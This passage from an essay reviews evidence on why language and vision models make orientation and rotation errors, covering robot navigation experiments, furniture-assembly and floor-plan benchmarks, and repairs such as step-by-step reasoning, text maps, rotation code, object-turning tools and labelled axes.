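Angle conventions also differ in robotics. On a compass, 0° is north and angles increase clockwise, whereas in mathematics and much robot software, 0° lies along the x axis and angles increase counterclockwise. If x points east, compass heading h is the mathematical angle 90° − h, so a model that reads one as the other is off by 2h − 90°. The error is zero when the robot faces north-east, 90° when it faces east and 180° when it faces south-east. Mixing up y-up and z-up frames always gives a 90° error, so testing a few headings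 would be enough to tell the two mistakes apart.

The best recent evidence about robots points to lost headings more than to confused axes. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' control of simulated and real robots. In eleven navigation tasks, the model saw pictures from a forward-facing camera and set a four-legged robot's walking and turning speeds, while a separate program trained for walking moved the legs. The researchers tried adding several aids, including a cross in the middle of the picture, colours that showed distance, and the robot's heading in degrees. The heading helped in every model and setting they tested, while the cross and the colours made little difference. This is what we would expect if the models were losing track of the robot's state. If they had often misread the angle convention, the extra number would probably have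 misled them.

Conventions did matter in another of their experiments, in which models moved a robot arm. The researchers deleted earlier parts of the models' history to test how much the models relied on it. When they deleted the first turn, the models stopped following basic conventions and went round in loops, so the researchers always kept that turn. They don't report how often this happened, but the failure suggests that the models depended on written instructions for the conventions and could not recover them from later pictures.

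The arm experiments also give the clearest sign that anchoring can be the problem. One aid was a cursor that the model could move over the picture from the arm's own camera to find out what object was at a given point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% over 50 attempts. The cursor ties a phrase such as "the plate" to one place in front of the robot. It also gives a distance, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since a map of distances over the whole picture had little effect.

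Berman and colleagues also replaced the camera's pictures with written descriptions from another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models were evidently using information from the pictures that the descriptions left out.

In runs with a real robot, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a small bin to the left of the cross on its picture and concluded that the way was clear. But the robot was wide enough that the bin was still in its path. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and headed for the door. The researchers had few such runs, so these examples are useful mainly for suggesting situations to include in larger tests.

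### How fast models that see are improving

Karvonen wrote in April 2025 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hardly improved in two years at seeing what the brass part looked like. Models have since improved quickly on related visual tasks. The results below all come from models that were trained on images and tested on pictures or video, so they don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

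In one test, tracked by the research group Epoch AI, models look for mistakes in assembled IKEA furniture from a photograph, such as a bracket facing the wrong way. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model found 28% of the mistakes in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra found about 80% in September 2026. Finding a misplaced bracket this way means comparing the photograph with the correct assembly, which is easier than working out from words alone how the bracket should face. GPT-6 Astra was still too slow to guide someone during assembly.

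Video seems to be harder. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about videos of people assembling furniture, such as which parts connect and in what order. People got more than 94% right and the best models about 41%, according to a radio station's summary (101.5 The Fox, *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*). The models included GPT-5, which is older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between the two tests partly reflects the models' age.

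Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests how well models draw the floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. Random plans would score 0 and perfect plans 1. GPT-5.5, which was among the leaders when the test came out in May 2026, scored 0.362. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 0.586, the same as humans, but the humans drew only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the tie is approximate.

Half of the score depends on which rooms connect to which, and only 5% on orientation. Before scoring, the program tries every quarter turn and mirror image of the plan and uses the best match. This is reasonable for a test of how rooms connect, because the photographs don't show which way is north. But a model that swaps left and right throughout an apartment loses no marks, even though a builder who followed its plan would build the apartment's mirror image.

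## Which repairs work, and what that says about the cause

Fixing an error can reveal more about its cause than counting how often it occurs. Suppose a model gets the bracket question wrong, then gets it right when it can write out its steps first. Writing the steps gave it more room to work out the answer but no new contact with brackets. If missing contact had caused the error, the error should have remained.

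A successful repair can rule out missing contact with the world as the cause of an error only if it adds nothing from the world, as with written steps or a sketch made of text. If the repair adds new pictures or measurements of a scene, missing contact is still a possible cause.

### Writing out the steps

The written-scene test by Guo and colleagues includes two models trained only on text, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-8B. Both answered the same questions directly and after reasoning step by step.

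| Share correct | DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking another person's or object's viewpoint | 33.1% | 47.3% | 31.6% | 49.6% |
| Judging how the viewer or an object moved | 60.6% | 85.8% | 56.4% | 78.2% |
| "Pure mental rotation" | 36% | 37% | 24% | 27% |

On viewpoint and movement, scores rose by 14 to 25 points, though neither model learned anything new about the scenes. A lack of contact with physical objects therefore can't explain the errors that disappeared. The rotation scores hardly changed, but a model can sometimes answer those LEGO questions by matching words, so they are weak evidence about rotation either way.

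Reasoning doesn't always help. It lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score on outdoor navigation from 19.7% to 12.0%. On viewpoint questions about Pan and colleagues' house descriptions, it helped some models and hurt others. On Yang and colleagues' turning test, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 42% to 72% with two turns but lowered it from 44% to 40% with five, perhaps because the researchers cut the model's reasoning short.

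An experiment on counting suggests that written steps should work when a model can name each thing it has to track. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) asked image-trained models to count up to eight shapes in a picture. When the shapes were separate and each had its own colour, a model trained to reason was 99.7% accurate. When the shapes overlapped, that training made no significant difference. A model can write "the red one, the blue one" to track which shapes it has counted, but it has no such names for overlapping shapes. Written steps suit the bracket question because its parts and directions all have names.

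### Drawing a map in text

Models can also sketch a scene with text characters instead of describing it. In *Mind's Eye of LLMs*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to "Visualize the state after each reasoning step" and compared this with asking it to think step by step. In one task, GPT-4 had to fill a small rectangle with tiles and decide which of two versions of a tile would fit. The versions could be rotations or reflections of each other. GPT-4 scored 54.2% with the step-by-step prompt and 63.9% with the visualization prompt. Guessing would score 50%, so it did little better than chance without the sketches and modestly better with them. GPT-4's vision version, which was given a picture of the puzzle, scored 49.6%.

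When GPT-4 had to find objects on a three-by-three map described in words, the sketches raised its accuracy from 54% to 59%, though with 200 questions that gain could be chance. In the tile puzzles, only 24% of the final drawings showed the correct position, but when the drawing was correct, GPT-4 chose the right tile 77% of the time. For movements around a ring, sketching did slightly worse than step-by-step reasoning without sketches (49.5% against 52.5%), because GPT-4 could solve those problems by adding and subtracting.

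Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, tested drawing a map separately from using one. Each of their 1,000 test questions gives the relative positions of up to eight things, in terms such as "above" and "lower left", then asks how two of them relate. The models answered from the description alone, after drawing their own map, or with a correct map supplied.

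| Share correct | Description only | Own map first | Correct map supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 83.8% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.3% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Drawing a map before answering lowered every model's score, because the models' maps showed only 12% to 50% of the described relations correctly. Giving the models a correct map raised every score. A short program could draw that map from the description, so it adds no new facts about the world, and the errors it removed did not come from a lack of contact with the world. But the map already fits all the relations into one layout, which is the hardest part of the task.

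Models can learn to build layouts. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to draw maps from 4,000 examples, and its score on the original questions rose from 75.0% to 82.2%, even though it no longer drew anything before answering. Training it to read maps instead left it at 73.7%. Map-drawing practice also added 9.9 points on StepGame, the older test about neighbouring points, while map-reading practice lowered the score by 6.1. The largest gain from map-drawing practice was 43 points on SpartQA, but map-reading practice raised the score there by 44, so much of the improvement may have come from something other than learning to build layouts.

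No object rotates in these questions, so they can't show whether map practice would help with the bracket. *Grid Spatial Understanding* provides closer evidence because Llama 3.1 8B improved sharply at following turns after training on written solutions. In the turning test by Yang and colleagues, further training on text also raised scores far more than image training had, even when it changed only 32 attention heads.

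### Coordinates and code

A model that can run code doesn't have to imagine the turn at all. For a quarter turn clockwise, seen from above, with x pointing east, y north and z up, the rotation matrix is

```
R = [  0  1  0 ]
    [ -1  0  0 ]
    [  0  0  1 ]
```

The program below stores the bracket's three arrows (long arm, short arm, and the direction the countersink faces) as the columns of a table and rotates all three at once.

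```
import numpy as np
before = np.column_stack([[0, 2, 0], [1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1]])
R = np.array([[0, 1, 0], [-1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1]])
after = R @ before
check = np.linalg.det(after) / np.linalg.det(before)
```

The columns of `after` are (2, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which point east, south and up. Both determinants are −2, the signed volume calculated earlier, so `check` is 1.

The last line can also test a model's answer in words. "Long arm east, short arm north, countersink up" becomes (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The determinant of these vectors is +2, so the check gives −1, and no rotation of the bracket could produce that answer. If the answer has the countersink facing down, the check gives 1 again, because turning the bracket over produces that position. The test therefore needs the direction of the countersink as well as the directions of the arms.

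The signed-volume check does not catch a turn in the wrong direction, because such a turn leaves the signed volume unchanged. A model can make that mistake by putting 90° instead of −90° into the usual textbook matrix, which is for counterclockwise rotation. Running the calculation in code removes arithmetic errors, but the model still has to translate "clockwise, seen from above" into the right signs.

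Several recent papers report large gains from giving models coordinates or code, but the coordinates come from pictures. *World2Mind* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that estimates depth from images or video of a scene, finds the objects, and returns a text list with each object's position, size and angle as seen from above. On the rotation questions in MindCube, a test with several views of each scene, the toolkit raised GPT-5.2 from 48.5% to 68.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 29.0% to 45.0%. Gemini 3 Pro was already at 93.0% and gained half a point. On questions about relative direction in a video-based test, however, Gemini 3 Pro gained 23 points and GPT-5.2 gained less than one.

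In *pySpatial* (2026), the model writes programs that work on a 3D reconstruction of the scene. With this system, GPT-4o's score on MindCube rose from 42.3% to 62.7%. Of the remaining errors, 13% came from reconstructions that gave the program nothing useful, and 20% from the model's reasoning after the program had run.

These gains don't fit the repair inference, because a reconstruction adds new measurements of the scene. Ruan and colleagues also withheld the pictures and gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 only the text list. On object sizes and route planning, both came close to their scores with pictures. Both models were trained on images, though Ruan and colleagues describe this as a result about text-only models. The experiment shows that information from a camera can reach a model as numbers, but it doesn't measure what a model trained only on text could do with them.

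None of these studies measures how much code helps with a question asked entirely in words, like the bracket question. Coordinates alone do not always help, since GPT-4o did better on the grid task with turning directions when the researchers removed them.

### Letting the model turn the object

Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, let GPT-5.2 turn virtual objects and see the results, which is closer to handling real ones. Each of their 40 problems shows a stack of cubes and three others, and asks which of the three can't be a rotation of the original. Guessing would score 33%. The model could send commands such as "left:30" to a program that stored each stack in three dimensions, turned it, and sent back a picture. They required at least five rounds because the model otherwise tended to answer straight away.

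| Condition | Share correct | Problems correct, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 50% | 20 |
| Turning the stacks, ten runs | 50–62.5% | 20–25 |
| Told to view a full 360° turn, one run | 52.5% | 21 |
| Allowed to reset the stacks | 85–97.5% | 34–39 |
| People, in the study that published the problems | 79.2% | – |

With only 40 problems, the benefit of the tool is uncertain. A model that gets 20 right could have a true success rate from about 35% to 65%, and 25 right is within that range. Repeating the runs ten times averages out some of the luck in the answers, but none of the luck in which problems were chosen. The benefit of the reset is much clearer, since the lowest result with a reset is nine problems above the best run without one.

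The reset worked because it lined up the stacks for the model. Hayashi and Hirata had built matching stacks in the same coordinates, so a reset brought them to exactly the same view, and the model only had to notice which picture was different. Real blocks have no reset button. GPT-5.2 could compare the stacks once they were lined up, but it was poor at lining them up itself. In a separate test, it had up to 12 rounds to turn one stack until it matched another, and it succeeded with 14 of 80 pairs. VGGT, a smaller network trained to work out camera positions from pictures, found the right turn for 41 of the 80 in a single step.

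GPT-5.2 also had trouble identifying which way a stack had turned. The researchers showed it pictures of a stack before and after a 15° turn, one pair for each of six directions. It answered "right" four times and "up" twice, and was correct only when the turn was to the right. Its answers look more like a bias towards answering "right", similar to the lean towards the right hand in video tests, than a swap of left and right, which would have made it answer "left" for the turn to the right. Six questions can't establish that, though.

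Budny and colleagues found a similar effect with flat shapes. They showed models two letter-like shapes, one of them rotated, and asked whether they were the same or mirror images. Errors increased with the angle, especially beyond 75°. OpenAI's o3 was almost perfect when it could rotate the pictures with a tool. Rotating a picture adds no information, so missing contact can't explain the errors the tool removed. Once the shapes were lined up, o3 could easily tell a shape from its mirror image. The same tool would help less with a photograph of a bracket, because turning a photograph doesn't show the other side of the metal.

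Both experiments used image-trained models and pictures, so neither measures what a model can learn from text. But they show that seeing objects, and even controlling how they turn, isn't enough to make a model's orientation judgements reliable. If a text-trained model fails at a similar task, we can't assume that pictures would have prevented it. Hayashi and Hirata did not run a version in words, which would give the model the coordinates of each cube and a program that returns the coordinates after a turn.

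They conclude that leading models lack basic abilities needed to interpret a turning object, such as sensitivity to depth and movement. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that part of the problem lies later, between what a model takes in and what it answers. The study showed 12 image-trained models pairs of photographs of products on a turntable. On average, the models were right 87.8% of the time about whether a product had turned. They were right only 40.5% of the time about whether the turn was small, medium or large, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people.

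When asked for the exact angle, three open models answered 0°, 90° or 180° nearly every time. They did the same when the researchers removed the photographs, so the preference comes from a bias in the models, not from the pictures. Yet simple probes of the models' internal activity estimated the approximate size of the turn more accurately than the models' answers did. Wang and colleagues trained a small decoder to extract this information and give it back to the model as text, which raised the average score over eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points in the three models they tried.

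The decoder received the same photographs as the model, so the repair added no new pictures of the object. But the researchers had trained the decoder on labelled views of other objects, which taught it how the model's activity corresponds to real angles. The repair therefore supplied a link to real angles as well as extra processing capacity.

### Supplying an anchor

An anchor can also be as simple as a set of axes drawn on the picture. Monjoree and Yan (2026), in *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence*, tested GPT-5.6 on 30 problems from a standard test of spatial ability, using both the original drawings and a version with labelled x, y and z axes. Each problem shows one object before and after an unknown rotation, and the model must pick which of five pictures shows a second object after the same rotation.

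The study compared plain answers with three kinds of instruction. The first set out fixed steps: find a distinctive feature such as a notch, work out how it moved, apply the same turn to the second object, and rule out options in a table. The second added five worked examples. The third let the model improve the instructions itself and try other strategies when its confidence was low. The fixed steps helped considerably on the drawings with axes but only a little on those without. Results did not differ significantly among the three kinds of instruction, so the worked examples had no clear extra benefit. But only 25 problems were left after the examples were set aside, so each answer changed the score by 4 percentage points and only a large benefit would have been detectable.

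In an earlier study of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2, drawing the axes alone made no significant difference. Those models scored between 16.7% and 23.3% on the original drawings, about the same as guessing. Labelled axes seem to help only a model that has a procedure for using them. The axes may fix a convention, or they may just give the model a named feature to follow from one picture to the next, as the colours did in the counting experiment.

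The closest verbal equivalent to drawing axes is stating the frame of reference. *FoREST* (2025) tested models on questions that used a different frame from the description. Prompting the models to identify the frame before answering improved their average accuracy. Converting a description from the camera's viewpoint to an object's own remained hard, with a best score of 55.5%. Llama 3, the only model in the study without image training, also wrongly reversed left and right. It may have misapplied the rule for a person facing the speaker. We can't tell from one model whether the lack of image training was responsible.

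An anchor also has to be linked to the particular object it describes. *Boosting MLLM Spatial Reasoning with Geometrically Referenced 3D Scene Representations* (2026) reports that GPT-5, given numerical data on a scene's geometry along with pictures of the scene, made little use of the data unless labels linked it to objects in the pictures. In principle, GPT-5 could have worked out these links from the camera settings, but its calculations were unreliable, particularly when a question required several.

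None of these experiments isolates the effect of the simplest anchor, which is a single labelled photograph from the camera the model will use. The closest is Patel and Pavlick's experiment, in which GPT-3 learned a rotated set of compass directions from 20 labelled text grids.

### What each repair supports

The repairs support different causes, and some leave more than one possible.

| Repair | Adds new contact? | Cause it supports | Cause it weakens |
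|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | No | Lost track of state | Missing contact |
| Correct text map | No | Trouble combining relations | Missing contact |
| Training on written turns or maps | No | Habit, or too little practice | Missing contact |
| Turn computed in code | Not if the numbers come from the words | Slips in arithmetic | Missing contact |
| Coordinates from a 3D reconstruction | Yes | Several remain possible | None clearly |
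| Turning objects and viewing the result | Yes | Trouble reading and planning turns | Too few views of the object |
| Lining up the objects or pictures | No new objects | Trouble aligning them | Inability to compare shapes |
| Drawn axes with fixed steps | Labels only | Mismatched convention or no anchoring | None clearly |

For questions asked in words, the evidence mostly counts against a lack of contact with physical objects as the cause of rotation errors. The evidence is more mixed for pictures and machines, because the repairs that work there often add an anchor or do the alignment for the model.

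Even a repair that adds no contact with objects can mislead us about the cause of an error. Someone who can't picture a shape turning may still get the answer with pencil and paper, but they needed them because they couldn't picture the turn. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports what may be the same situation in language models. When the models had to keep track of a heading, they scored close to chance, and probes could hardly find the heading in any layer. Their wrong answers leaned towards common directions such as north and east. The models did best when the task was a program working on coordinates, where many of their mistakes were in arithmetic.

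A model like that could calculate that the bracket's short arm points south without representing the bracket's heading internally. A correct answer reached this way is still good evidence that the bracket question doesn't require contact with brackets, but it doesn't show that the model has learned what people learn by turning one over in their hands.

An error that survives a repair is weak evidence that missing contact with objects caused it, because the model may have carried out the repair incorrectly. Models answered worse with text maps they had drawn themselves but better with correct maps, so the first result showed only that they drew the maps badly.
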